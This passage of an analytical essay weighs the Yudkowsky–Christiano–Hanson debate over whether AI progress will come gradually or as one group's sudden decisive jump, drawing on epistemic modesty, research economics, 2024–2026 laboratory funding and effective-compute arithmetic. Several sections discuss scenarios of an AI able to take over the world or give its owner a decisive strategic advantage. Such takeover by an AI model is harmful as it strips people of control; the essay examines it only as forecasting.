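Sandkühler and colleagues later tested the idea in a small randomized trial, published in 2022. For four weeks, 62 patients with winter depression either spent at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home or sat in front of a standard lightbox for half an hour a day. Both groups improved considerably, with no significant difference between them. Among the patients in bright rooms, those with more light tended to improve more, but this finding was exploratory. The trial doesn't settle whether extra light helps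 people like Yudkowsky's wife, for whom a lightbox had already failed. He was right that the idea deserved a proper test and that researchers had been slow to run one. But there is still no good evidence that doctors were overlooking a better treatment for most patients.

### For and against modesty

Yudkowsky blames much of this reluctance on modest epistemology. He thinks people embrace it partly from anxiety about being wrong and partly from an urge to keep others in their place. On his account, when an amateur proposes a new treatment, listeners hear a claim to be better than doctors, and they react to the bid for status instead of asking how well that part of medicine works.

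In *Book Review*, Alexander finds this unpersuasive. If John has never taken a math class, we can reasonably doubt his proof of a famous unsolved conjecture without caring about his status. Alexander thinks people are more likely using a rule that is often right and sometimes misapplying it. Alexander's father used to leave sales presentations for time-share apartments convinced that he should buy one, then give up the idea when his family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it. Modesty kept him from making a mistake, but successes like this get little attention.

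Lewis (2017) goes much further in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, arguing that on almost every subject people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally capable person. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their evidence. Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knows only this should settle on 60 percent, since neither is more likely to be right. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because the evidence doesn't change depending on who is looking at it.

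The benefit grows with numbers. If individual guesses have a typical error of σ and the errors are independent, the average of n guesses has a typical error of σ/√n, so a hundred guesses are ten times as accurate as one. But if each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error of the average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ at 0.3, averaging a hundred guesses leaves an error of about 0.55σ, and averaging a million barely reduces it. Lewis acknowledges that modesty can itself create this correlation. If Beatrice moves to 60 percent because of Adam, and a third person then averages their stated views, Adam's opinion counts one and a half times. Lewis therefore suggests that people report what they would think on their own evidence and keep their adjusted view for private use.

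Lewis's hardest challenge to Yudkowsky is the question "How are you better?", which he puts to anyone who thinks the experts are compromised. Showing that economists have political biases isn't enough, because amateurs have them too and know less about economics. A drug company may care more about profit than truth, but it is easier to get good results from a drug that works. Even if one group of experts is hopeless, a neighboring group may not be. In the early 1940s, for example, explosives specialists would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project knew otherwise. A modest observer could have done well by finding the physicists. That takes judgment about which experts are relevant, as he admits, and the more judgment it takes, the less modest the method becomes.

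Scott Sumner, the economist whom Yudkowsky trusted on Japan, takes a position close to Lewis's. In a passage that Lewis quotes, Sumner says he should keep arguing for his own view because that helps the profession find the truth, but that if he were dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy instead of his own. Lewis describes the best contrarians he knows of as epistemic venture capitalists, who are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than right.

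This comparison suggests that modesty need not stop anyone from trying a neglected idea. A venture capitalist can believe that a startup will probably fail and still invest, because the return would be so large if it succeeded. Similarly, a researcher can accept the expert opinion that an idea has a 2 percent chance of working and decide that testing it is worth $5 million. Modesty is harmful when people treat an unlikely idea as impossible, or punish whoever tried it. Yudkowsky may be right that some people can't work hard on something they expect to fail. Lewis accepts that groundbreaking researchers may have to be overconfident, though he sees this as a drawback that the rest of the community should moderate.

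In *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson asks how people can know they are entitled to disagree. Yudkowsky cites habits such as following the rules of probability and practicing against common biases. Hanson replies that Yudkowsky gives no evidence that people with these habits judge disputes more accurately, or that the difference is large enough to justify his confidence. Hanson adds that these people would have to judge their own reliability better than the experts in the dispute do, which is a much higher standard than doing better than the public. He also notes that many groups think they are right on the grounds that they care more about the truth than their opponents do.

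*Comment on SSC's Review of Inadequate Equilibria*, a LessWrong reply to Alexander's review, argues that the account of broken institutions gives Hanson what he is asking for, since readers can learn from it when to trust experts. This answers him only partly, because knowing that central bankers have weak incentives is a reason to listen to their critics, but those critics disagree with one another, and the incentives don't show which of them is correct. Hanson does accept that someone trying to make a big advance may do well to assume they are better than average at the subject, at least while working on it.

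### What happened with Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic involved several of these causes, and both sides can find support in it. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and within days the American company Moderna had designed the vaccine it later sold. US regulators didn't authorize any Covid vaccine until December, with most of the intervening time spent on trials and manufacturing. Yudkowsky's complaint about the missing factories fits the first cause well, because a vaccine maker might have saved the world trillions of dollars and kept only a small part of that. Officials also take more blame for harm from a vaccine they approve than for deaths that earlier approval would have prevented.

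Yet vaccines had normally taken years to develop, and this time the incentives changed quickly. Through Operation Warp Speed, the US government ordered doses in advance and paid companies to start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. That removed much of the risk that had made early factories unattractive. The response looks months slower than necessary when compared with what was possible, but remarkably fast when compared with earlier vaccines. This matters for AI because large payments got private companies to act quickly, and a company with a promising AI method already expects large payments if the method works.

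### A cause for every failure

With so many causes to choose from, a critic can nearly always find one to explain a missed opportunity afterwards. If a field ignores an idea that later succeeds, the critic can blame rewards, distrust, a bad equilibrium or conformity. Nobody looks for these causes when a field adopts such an idea at once. Yudkowsky expects some readers to see one of his causes and conclude that they can profit from solving the problem.

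Finding one of these causes in a field is strong evidence that the field is failing only if the causes are much less common in fields that work well. Suppose that 90 percent of failing fields have at least one of them, and so do 80 percent of healthy ones. If we first thought a field had a 20 percent chance of failing, finding a cause would raise that to only about 22 percent. These numbers are made up, but the real evidence may be about as weak, since nearly every large organization has some people with poor incentives.

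A real cause may also explain only a small part of a problem. In cases like Omegaven, Yudkowsky blames the cost and delay of FDA approval more than venture capitalists' skepticism about new drugs. But Shulman doubts that trial requirements explain the long decline in how many new drugs each research dollar produces. Regulation increased over the same period, yet the decline didn't speed up much in response, and he gives more weight to rising labor costs and to the easier discoveries having been made first. A commenter on Yudkowsky's book reports a similar pattern in military history. Early writers often say that commanders made obvious mistakes, but later scholars find that only some of these were genuine mistakes and that in the other cases the commanders lacked information or had no better option.

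Yudkowsky's remedy is to build an explicit model of each field and check what it predicts. One might explain the infants' deaths by supposing that parents don't much care about newborn babies. If that were true, few parents would have gone to extraordinary lengths to save one, so the long monthly drives to Boston count against the theory. He also recommends betting. After reading polemics against string theory, he suspected that theoretical physicists weren't good enough to predict a new kind of particle, so he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would find the Higgs boson. Experiments had already ruled out 90 percent of the range where it could be. Physicists found it in the remaining 10 percent, and he concluded that he had misjudged the field.

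The Higgs bet shows the remedy working and also why it isn't enough by itself. Yudkowsky had a plausible account of a broken academic field, and he might have gone on believing it if an experiment hadn't clearly shown within a few years that it was wrong. It is harder to test the belief that AI researchers are neglecting a decisive idea, because nobody can observe a missed idea until somebody finds it. A model of that neglect is weak evidence unless its author specifies in advance what kind of idea the field will neglect and counts the ideas of that kind that people tried anyway. Yudkowsky's book doesn't do this for AI.

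### The same causes in AI research

Yudkowsky's toy model of academia applies fairly directly to academic AI researchers, because they depend on publications and citations for jobs. At the model's rate of two citations per day of work, an idea that needs 500 working days before it gives any result is sure to be tried only if it can be expected to earn 1,000 citations on average. If it has a 5 percent chance of working, success would have to bring 20,000. Some people will try it for less, out of curiosity or ambition, but there is no guarantee that anyone will. If the model is right, academics will neglect ideas that take a long time to produce results and usually fail.

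The effect of conference reviewing is probably smaller. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had two separate committees judge the same 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23 percent of them. Random errors don't keep ideas hidden for long, because authors can submit to another conference or put the paper and code online. A prejudice that nearly all reviewers share would do more harm, because resubmitting wouldn't help and young researchers would learn to avoid the subject.

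Yudkowsky thinks the AI field had a taboo against discussing artificial general intelligence. He says a careful essay by Stephen Hawking failed to break it in 2014, and that it broke only when Elon Musk said building such a system was like summoning a demon. As late as 2017, he often heard from AI researchers who worried about the risks but didn't dare say so publicly. These are his impressions, and staying silent about risks is different from failing to pursue a profitable method. But they suggest that researchers paid attention to what their colleagues considered respectable.

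Inside companies, managers or research committees decide who gets computing power. A manager can be in the position of Alexander's central banker. If a fashionable project fails, everyone agrees that it was worth trying, but if a strange one fails, the manager is blamed for wasting money against colleagues' advice. Companies can reduce this problem by giving researchers shares and some freedom to choose their own work. A researcher who is still refused computing power can leave, whereas leaving wouldn't have helped a doctor get Omegaven for a patient.

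The causes seem most dangerous together when an unproven idea needs a very large training run. A manager may hear from fifty researchers who each want an expensive run and all sound confident. A researcher can best stand out by running a small experiment that anyone can check, much as the seller of a sound car can have a mechanic inspect it. This mostly solves the lemons problem if the method already helps a little at small scale. But a researcher whose method helps only at large scale has nothing to show until somebody pays for the full run, and the manager who pays risks their reputation.

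A founder with enough money can avoid much of this. Founders who own a large part of their company gain directly from being right, and they don't have to convince a committee. They can ignore academic prestige. Even if conventional thinking dominates the field, one founder who doesn't share it is enough to pursue an opportunity it overlooks. A rich investor acting alone has most of the same advantages.

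This freedom shrinks as the cost of a convincing test rises. Many founders and investors could act on their own judgment if a test cost a few million dollars, but nearly all of them would need other people's money if it cost several billion, and the problems of shared opinion and later funding rounds would return. An overlooked AI method is therefore much more likely to stay overlooked if even a modest version of it is expensive to test.

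## The economic case that large unexploited gains are rare

A good idea can go unused because testing it is expensive, people share the same opinions, or managers are cautious. But the larger the potential gain, the more people try to capture it. Christiano, Shulman and Hanson think that in a busy and profitable field this incentive usually outweighs those obstacles, so they expect AI to improve in many modest steps.

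### How competition uses up large gains

Suppose a small company spends $1 million a year on a computing task. An engineer who makes the task 1 percent more efficient saves $10,000, which may not cover the engineer's time. A change that saves 30 percent would be worth $300,000, but a company with three busy engineers may well not have found it yet.

Now suppose the task becomes so valuable that companies spend $1 billion a year on it. The 30 percent saving is worth $300 million, and hundreds of engineers are looking for it. After one of them finds it, the 1 percent savings are still worth up to $10 million each, enough to pay a whole team. People therefore tend to make the easiest large improvements while a field is still growing. The remaining improvements cost more to find and yield less, so the leading system advances in small steps, and a rival that misses one improvement falls only slightly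 behind.

The economic argument only works for gains that somebody can see, or can find a small part of by accident. A company can tell its engineers to cut a computing bill by 30 percent, but not to look for a method that nobody has thought of. A large budget helps find such methods only indirectly, by letting more people try strange things.

Christiano thinks a new kind of technology, even an unexpected one, is typically worse at first than the one it will replace. In a small field, hardly anyone may pay attention until the new technology takes the lead. In a big field, he says, people usually start investing well before then, as they did with solar power, digital computers and early automobiles. An observer can then track how fast both technologies are improving and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

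### Half the money, six months earlier

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano applied this reasoning to the most powerful AI systems. He argues that if somebody can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise $X/2 to train one that could "merely radically transform the world", because they would then have had six months of absurd profits. Yudkowsky and Christiano later argued over this passage.

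If X is $10 billion, the earlier group needs $5 billion. With profits of $100 billion a year, it would earn $50 billion in the six months before the stronger system arrived. Risk aside, the attempt would be a mistake only if the weaker system earned less than $5 billion in that time.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier group, since somebody could have raised $2.5 billion six months before that. Ten steps cover five years and bring the cost down to about $10 million. If every step is profitable, AI that could take over the world comes at the end of a long series of profitable systems, and whoever builds it must compete with companies that grew rich on the earlier ones. Christiano makes a similar argument about force. If an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, somebody else could have gained a fairly large military advantage sooner and for less money, and used it to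 take the owner's resources.

The argument's weakest assumption is that half the money buys something nearly as useful. If usefulness depends on crossing a threshold, $5 billion might buy a system that earns almost nothing. Yudkowsky accepts that people could get rich from a more primitive version if the technology, the abilities it produces and the environment in which people use it all change smoothly, but he doesn't expect all three to do so. He also considers earlier profits less important than Christiano does. He says a company might make a lot of money selling superhuman translation for six months, and everyone would still die when the stronger system arrived.

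Christiano thinks a technology could have enormous effects at once if people build its first version only after everything else it needs has become very advanced. If they build it earlier, while it is still almost useless, its effects can grow gradually as they improve it. His example in 2021 was Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, which he thought was a much better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful.

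Yudkowsky also doubts that investors have the foresight the argument requires. In September 2021, markets swung sharply around Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer, several weeks after he had begun reading about its troubles. He asked why investment in AI, where far fewer people can take part, should come early and smoothly if prices can react that late in a market with so many traders. Christiano pointed out that the overall market had fallen only 1.5 percent over a few days, after drifting down 2.5 percent in the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the wider swings close to Evergrande.

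The comparison is imperfect because share prices can change as quickly as opinions, but a new AI system takes time to build. Investors' surprise at news therefore doesn't imply a jump in technology. Still, the example counts against assuming that somebody with $5 billion will always recognize the right moment to spend it.

### Progress as a sum of small contributions

In a discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Shulman said that thousands or millions of people contribute to technology, and that the value of their ideas is spread widely enough for the law of large numbers to work fairly well. Under this law, the average of many independent contributions is much more predictable than any one of them. He thinks the law has held for computer science too.

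For example, if a field makes an average of 10,000 equal improvements a year and they arrive independently, the yearly total typically varies by about 100, or 1 percent. If it makes an average of four, the total typically varies by two, or 50 percent. Even with many improvements, progress is not smooth if one is larger than all the others combined.

Shulman expects AI progress to accelerate wildly once AI systems help improve the hardware and software they run on. A secret algorithm that causes an unprecedented leap at the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle", and he thinks that combination is much less likely. He thinks a field is more likely than usual to pass a given milestone during a stretch of unusually fast progress, such as when researchers moved neural networks onto graphics chips, but he expects most milestones to fall outside such stretches.

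His penalty may be too large if the two events are connected. Suppose the secret algorithm is what first allows AI to do AI research well. The leap would then cause the acceleration, so it would be no coincidence that they happened together. The leap itself would still be unusual, so some penalty would still be justified.

Hanson reaches a similar view from research on innovation in general. In *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, he says a vast literature shows that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small innovations. One team might jump far ahead if AI progress is unusually "lumpy", meaning it comes in fewer and larger pieces. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he repeats that innovation is rarely lumpy enough for one small system to take over the world suddenly. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks intelligence is more like living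 organisms and industry, which progress through many little things, than like an academic subject that people can reduce to a few simple principles.

Lumpiness also affects how much having many competitors limits the leader's advantage. In a 2008 list that Hanson and Yudkowsky later republished, Hanson wrote that with more competitors, the best beats the second best by less, though it beats the average by more. This is true if results follow a bell curve, where the best of ten competitors leads the runner-up by about 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the best of a hundred leads by about 0.36.

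But suppose large results are more common, so that a result twice as large is only four times as rare. The best result is then, on average, twice the second best, whether there are ten competitors or ten thousand. The same list includes leaks of information, which let rivals copy the leader. Hanson thinks these leaks are the main reason farming and industry produced less unequal results than some earlier innovations, such as the first form of life, which seems to have eliminated all others.

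In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argues that very lumpy advances are rare, as are techniques that improve many abilities and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long. A technique with all three features should be rarer still. If each feature occurred independently in one case out of 20, all three would occur together in one out of 8,000. However, they probably aren't independent. A technique that improves many abilities is more likely to produce a large advance, and its owner has more reason to keep it secret. Multiplying the three chances would therefore exaggerate how rare the combination is.

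### What other technologies can show about AI

Rob Bensinger of MIRI questioned whether the history of other technologies matters for AI. There may be an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as a person without huge amounts of computing power. Whether there is one is a fact about the physical world, and he saw no reason why the history of ships or bridges should bear on it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought there might be a connection if powerful ideas are easier to find in some worlds than in others, whatever the field, or if innovation is similarly competitive across fields. Ajeya Cotra made the narrower claim that the history shows how often people who are trying hard to improve something suddenly find a large improvement.

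Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier rate. Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps of at least ten years. About 32 percent of the trends had at least one large and clear jump, and on average these jumps made up 14 percent of a trend's total progress. But AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains that the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so the rates are at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. Trends in particular features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other measures. Grace leaves open whether trends become smoother when people work harder on them.

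That last question matters most for Christiano's argument. As a commenter on his discussion with Yudkowsky summarized it, the more effort people put into improving a measure, the more reliably it should keep to its trend, provided that effort also grows steadily. Cotra illustrated this with early aircraft. Almost nobody was trying to improve "height flown", so Christiano's view allows a sudden change in it. Many people were trying to reduce the cost of travel per mile, but the first flight did little to reduce it. Similarly, the steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years.

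Christiano accepts that the rule also works in reverse, and says his view definitely predicts that something is easier to improve if little money has gone into it before. He cites computer Go, where a large, well-funded team took over a problem that had attracted very little investment. His forecast for powerful AI therefore depends on a separate prediction that companies will by then be spending enormous amounts on every relevant technology, so much that they are limited mainly by the supply of skilled workers. If the decisive method comes from a part of AI that is still small and poorly funded, his argument gives much less reason to expect gradual progress.

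Whether a field is crowded often depends on how one defines it. When the Wright brothers began, many people were working on balloons and airships, but far fewer on heavier-than-air aircraft. This ambiguity could make Christiano's view impossible to refute, because if a small group built a decisive AI with an unusual technique, a defender could say that AI was crowded but the technique wasn't.

Christiano answers by defining the field by the task people want done. He would be surprised if a neglected technique suddenly overtook the best existing one at a task many people care about, even one as broad as making money. He thinks this sometimes happens but accounts for a minority of progress. Under this definition, his forecast would fail if an unusual technique suddenly produced a decisive AI, even a technique that hardly anyone had worked on before.

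### Why economists expect too little research

Economists have long argued that markets neglect research even when companies compete hard. Richard Nelson (1959), in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, pointed out that a company can't predict what basic research will discover, or whether the result will be useful in its own business. Other companies may get most of the benefit. He expected companies with many products to support more basic research, because they have more ways to use an unexpected result.

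Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describes a problem with selling knowledge. A buyer can't judge what an idea is worth before hearing it, but after hearing it no longer needs to pay for it. Inventors also have trouble insuring against failure, because full insurance would leave them little reason to work hard. Arrow concluded that markets will invest too little in research, especially basic research.

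He also showed that a monopolist gains less from a cost-saving invention than a competitive industry would, because the new profits partly replace profits it already earns. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from one method and could earn $12 billion from a better one. Switching would add only $2 billion a year, whereas a newcomer with the better method might gain the whole $12 billion. A successful AI company may therefore have less reason than an outsider to look for a replacement for its method, unless it fears a rival will find one first.

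In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American businesses kept only about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while consumers got most of the rest. The figure counts only profits above a normal return on investment. He inferred this average from data on the whole economy, so some innovators could have kept a far larger share.

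In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated what society gains from research. In their simplest calculation, they suppose that the United States stops all research for a year. It saves the cost of the research, about 2.7 percent of output, but loses a year of productivity growth, which leaves output about 1.8 percent lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, that permanent loss is worth 1.8/0.05, or 36 percent of one year's output. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of about $13 for each dollar of research.

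This first estimate is based on the assumptions that research causes all productivity growth and that its benefits arrive immediately. When Jones and Summers made more cautious assumptions, they still found it hard to get an average return below $4 per dollar spent. Counting gains in health or benefits to other countries could raise the return above $20.

### Public benefits and private profits

These estimates are strong evidence that a lot of valuable research never happens, but much weaker evidence that investors leave large profits untaken. If a dollar of research would bring society $13 but return only 90 cents to the company that pays for it, the company would lose money on the research and can turn it down while understanding the opportunity perfectly. Yudkowsky's scenario requires an advance that would have made its developer rich but that developers failed to pursue.

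Arrow's point about risk also applies to private profits. A company may refuse a project that would pay well on average because failure would ruin the company. But investors can reduce this problem by owning small shares of many such projects, and venture capital funds exist largely to do that.

An AI breakthrough would probably be easier to profit from than most research. A company can keep the trained model on its own computers and charge for access, so customers can see how well it works without learning how to build it. A general AI system would also be useful in many industries, so the company has less reason to worry that its discovery will be valuable only in somebody else's business.

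The low average share of value that innovators capture in Nordhaus's estimate is a poor explanation for the neglect of a cheap and decisive advance. Under the p × s × V condition, even 2.2 percent of a very large value justifies an attempt that is unlikely to succeed. The low share could help explain the neglect of an expensive advance.

Competition can even make companies spend more on research than is good for society. A company whose slightly better product takes $1 billion in sales from a rival may gain nearly all of it, while customers gain very little. Several companies may then pay for almost the same research, each hoping to finish first.

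Markets could well neglect the earliest work on an AI idea, however, because it is much closer to the basic research that Nelson described. A researcher who discovers why current systems learn slowly may have nothing to sell for ten years. Anyone can use the discovery once the researcher publishes it, and a colleague can take it to another company. The incentives improve once somebody has a small working system that customers would pay for, though the developer's profit still depends on how soon rivals can copy it. Economists' doubts therefore support Yudkowsky more on how a decisive idea originates than on what happens after it starts to work.

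### Money for unconventional laboratories

Most frontier developers train large language models to predict text and then improve them with further training. Since 2024, investors have also given billions of dollars to new laboratories whose founders think this approach is inadequate. Christiano's argument would be weaker if investors refused to fund anything else, because a better method from outside this approach would then have few potential backers.

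Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, helped start Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company raised $1 billion that September and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. It had no product and hadn't disclosed its method. Sutskever has said that scaling up existing training methods won't be enough and that AI needs new research ideas.

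Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doesn't believe language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He wants to build systems that learn how the physical world works by predicting its important features and ignoring unpredictable details. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which announced about $1 billion in funding in March 2026, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion before the new money. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. The company announced about $1.1 billion in funding in April 2026, at a valuation of about $5.1 billion.

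Even a 1 percent chance of becoming worth $500 billion would make a $5 billion valuation reasonable for one of these companies, so its investors may well have accepted long odds. The companies also raised enough money at the start to work for some time without convincing anyone else, which makes the problem of later funding rounds less severe.

However, all three founders were already among the most famous AI researchers. Investors could trust their records without judging their ideas, which largely removes the lemons problem. An unknown researcher with an equally good idea would have much more trouble raising $1 billion. LeCun's and Silver's ideas also weren't entirely neglected before, since Meta and Google DeepMind had paid for related research for years. The funding shows that prominent people can get money to challenge the dominant method, but it is only weak evidence about ideas that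 nobody prominent supports.

Investors also have to pick the right idea. Suppose 200 unconventional approaches look plausible, only one would lead to a decisive advance, and investors fund ten. If they choose at random, they have a 5 percent chance of funding the right one. Good judgment would improve those odds, but a preference for famous founders could make them worse if the best idea comes from someone with an unusual background. Even a laboratory with the right idea might run out of money before making it work.

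## From a missed idea to a sudden jump in AI

If one of these laboratories has the right idea and nearly everyone else has overlooked it, that alone wouldn't put the laboratory far ahead of the industry. The idea also has to produce a very large gain at once, before competitors find or copy it. Yudkowsky's argument in 2021 was mainly about ideas being overlooked.

### The argument from secrets

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated "Takeoff speeds", Yudkowsky complained that the essay describes a path to AGI without secrets in Thiel's sense. He made the argument in pieces over two days of chat. Put in order, the steps are roughly these:

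1. "Takeoff speeds" predicts smooth progress because it assumes that people will already be investing heavily in whatever leads to AGI. Nobody could then spend $1 billion on computing power for the key path before somebody else had spent $100 million on it.
2. For this to hold, many powerful people must know the right path and how profitable it is, and must be free to act on what they know.
3. Important technologies have often begun as odd prototypes, off to one side of where most of the money was going.
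4. Even in heavily traded markets, investors often react late to information that anyone could have read.
5. Nobody has given a good reason to think that AI will be different by the time AGI is near.
6. The industry could therefore spend a trillion dollars on AI while spending very little on the path that matters.

Yudkowsky objected mainly to treating a well-explored path as the default, so he concludes only that a hidden path is possible. Christiano doesn't rule one out. He has put the chance of something like Yudkowsky's scenario at 10 to 20 percent, so the two disagree about how likely it is.

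Christiano more or less accepted the first step as a description of his view. Yudkowsky asked him whether the decisive system had to be an obvious example of a technology that was already earning trillions of dollars. Christiano agreed that he predicts this, though he thought the wording could be more precise. He cares more about what the earlier systems can do than about how much of the technology they share. If some AI can improve itself explosively in a day, he expects that an AI built years earlier could have done so in a month, and that the earlier one would have set off the explosion.

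### Prototypes off to one side

Yudkowsky's main examples for the third step are the Wright brothers' Flyer and the first atomic pile. He compares the money behind the Flyer with all spending on better ways to travel, and the money behind the pile with all military research. Both projects belonged to large fields, but investment was spread too thinly to ensure that several groups would try the same thing. He also thinks it's misleading to say that each had slightly worse predecessors. An almost critical pile existed only an hour before the first critical one, and none of the Wrights' earlier prototypes flew 80 percent slower.

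Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed these examples a week later. Christiano replied that the Flyer needed a lot of improvement before it mattered, and that aviation became more like an ordinary industry as people improved it. He thinks the need for so much improvement is closely connected to why so few people had worked on flight. The Flyer's longest flight in December 1903 covered 852 feet, and the first scheduled airline to carry passengers by airplane opened ten years later, so investors who ignored the Wrights in 1903 still had years to change their minds.

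In another discussion among Christiano and colleagues, Cotra explained that on Christiano's view, the equivalent of the Wrights' first flight has already happened for the kind of AI that will transform the world, and that, like the original, it wasn't immediately a big deal. Bensinger asked how anyone could know that the first working AGI would be so feeble. He thought the quality of a first prototype depends mostly on the physical details of the technology, so the weakness of early airplanes is little evidence about AI. This seems right, but the Flyer doesn't give Yudkowsky much support either, since people did neglect heavier-than-air flight and the cost of travel still changed gradually.

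The atomic bomb had much larger effects from the beginning. Christiano called nuclear weapons the outer limit of what seemed plausible to him for AI, a case where someone could spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky said someone could surely draw a graph that made even nuclear weapons look like business as usual, perhaps by dividing destruction by the whole industry's spending. Christiano agreed that the bomb was more extreme than almost anything else, but thought it fell well short of what Yudkowsky expects from AI. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country that accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions. He thought that if it had taken a few more years and a few tens of billions more, the bomb would have been a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, but not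 an insane one.

But the bomb is a poor example of a neglected idea. The discovery of nuclear fission became public in early 1939, and within a few years Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan had all begun to study its military use. The United States built the bomb first largely because it could afford an enormous project in wartime. The jump was abrupt because of the physics of chain reactions.

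The Flyer was neglected and had small effects at first, while the bomb had large effects at once and several governments were pursuing it. A hidden breakthrough in AI would have to be neglected like the Flyer and have large effects at once like the bomb. Bitcoin may come closer to this. Yudkowsky asks where one can find an earlier cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and 10 percent of its transactions. But Bitcoin began in 2009 and took about twelve years to reach a total value of $1 trillion, so people had plenty of time to notice it too.

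### Money that arrives late

Yudkowsky's main example of investors reacting late was Evergrande, though he accepted that the 2 percent fall in world markets was close to noise. He also thought investors should have reacted sooner to Covid-19 and to the bad mortgages that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

A group can get far ahead in AI only if nearly everyone else stays wrong for a year or more. If investors were only several weeks late, as Yudkowsky thought they were over Evergrande, it would make little difference, because preparing and completing a large training run takes months. The mortgage crisis is a better example because a few investors began betting against mortgages in 2005, and most of the market took another two years or more to agree with them. The few who were right made fortunes, much as Yudkowsky imagines one group doing in AI.

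Christiano answered the fifth step by saying that AI had already changed. He said in 2021 that deep learning looked like "an absolutely stereotypical industry", growing quickly and more and more predictably. In his view, new ideas were still useful, but increasingly they helped only about as much as a modest increase in model size. More and more people could see the roadmap, though it wasn't yet as clear as the one for semiconductors. Yudkowsky said he certainly didn't imagine there was a roadmap to AGI.

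They may have been talking about different things. A company can know how much better a model ten times larger will predict text without knowing whether any such model will be AGI. Steady progress in text prediction gives investors confidence, but it doesn't show that they are on the right path to AGI.

### From neglect to a jump

Even if every step of Yudkowsky's argument is correct, it only explains how most of the industry could miss an important idea. For AI to improve suddenly when somebody finds that idea, most of the gain has to come from it alone, and it has to do little until it is complete. The first real trial also has to be nearly as large as the biggest existing training runs. And for one group to pull ahead, its rivals must be unable to copy the idea quickly.

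The size of a gain is easiest to judge in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If methods normally become r times as efficient each year, an idea that multiplies efficiency by g is worth

ln(g) / ln(r)

years of ordinary progress. Suppose an idea makes training 30 times as efficient. It is then worth 3.1 years if efficiency normally triples each year, or 1.9 years if it grows sixfold. (The rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.)

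This is the advantage at full scale, but people usually try a new idea on a small model first. With the tripling rate, the first trial of the same idea would compare with the best existing system as follows:

| Computing power in the first trial, compared with the largest existing run | Effective compute, compared with the best existing system | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 30 times | 3.1 years ahead |
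| One-tenth | 3 times | 1 year ahead |
| One-thirtieth | The same | On trend |
| One-hundredth | 0.3 times | 1.1 years behind |

At one-hundredth of full scale, the new system is somewhat worse than the best one. It still serves as a warning, because anyone who understood the field would find it remarkable that a system came so close with so little computing power. The jump also looks smaller if computing power is growing. If companies use four times as much of it each year while efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and even a 30-fold gain at full scale equals only 1.4 years of that growth.

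Yudkowsky has a reasonable answer to the argument that a small trial would give warning. He thinks a slightly worse AI often turns out to be irrelevant because it didn't produce the exciting result that persuaded a board to spend $100 million on scaling up. If a company sees the result at one-hundredth of full scale and goes straight to full scale, the warning lasts only as long as the larger run takes to prepare. It may also stay inside the company. Christiano accepts that big private projects can seem to appear suddenly, since outsiders see nothing until the company announces a result after perhaps 20 person-years of work. In 2021, he thought such surprises were already becoming rarer.

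A 30-fold gain can come from several ideas. Five separate ideas that each double efficiency produce a 32-fold gain together, and if different companies find them over three years, the result is the usual trend. The same is true of the parts of a single idea if each part helps on its own.

This is why Yudkowsky emphasizes systems that do nothing until the last part is in place. He imagines somebody combining perception, a library of concepts and several kinds of memory, all of which chimpanzees have, and then adding the ability to reflect. The system thinks like a human only after that last step, and its owners can then immediately make it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips. His more ordinary example is an AI system that works only after somebody tells its builders about a certain training trick. Christiano expects this to happen all the time to individual projects, but not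 to the best ones, whose builders have already used the easy tricks.

A threshold may also be predictable. In an atomic pile with a multiplication factor of k, where k is below one, each stray neutron leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself. That is 100 neutrons when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured the rising count as they stacked the layers of the first pile, and used it to predict which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. Outsiders did not see this coming, but Fermi could predict it because he knew what to measure. There is not yet any agreement on what to measure for AI.

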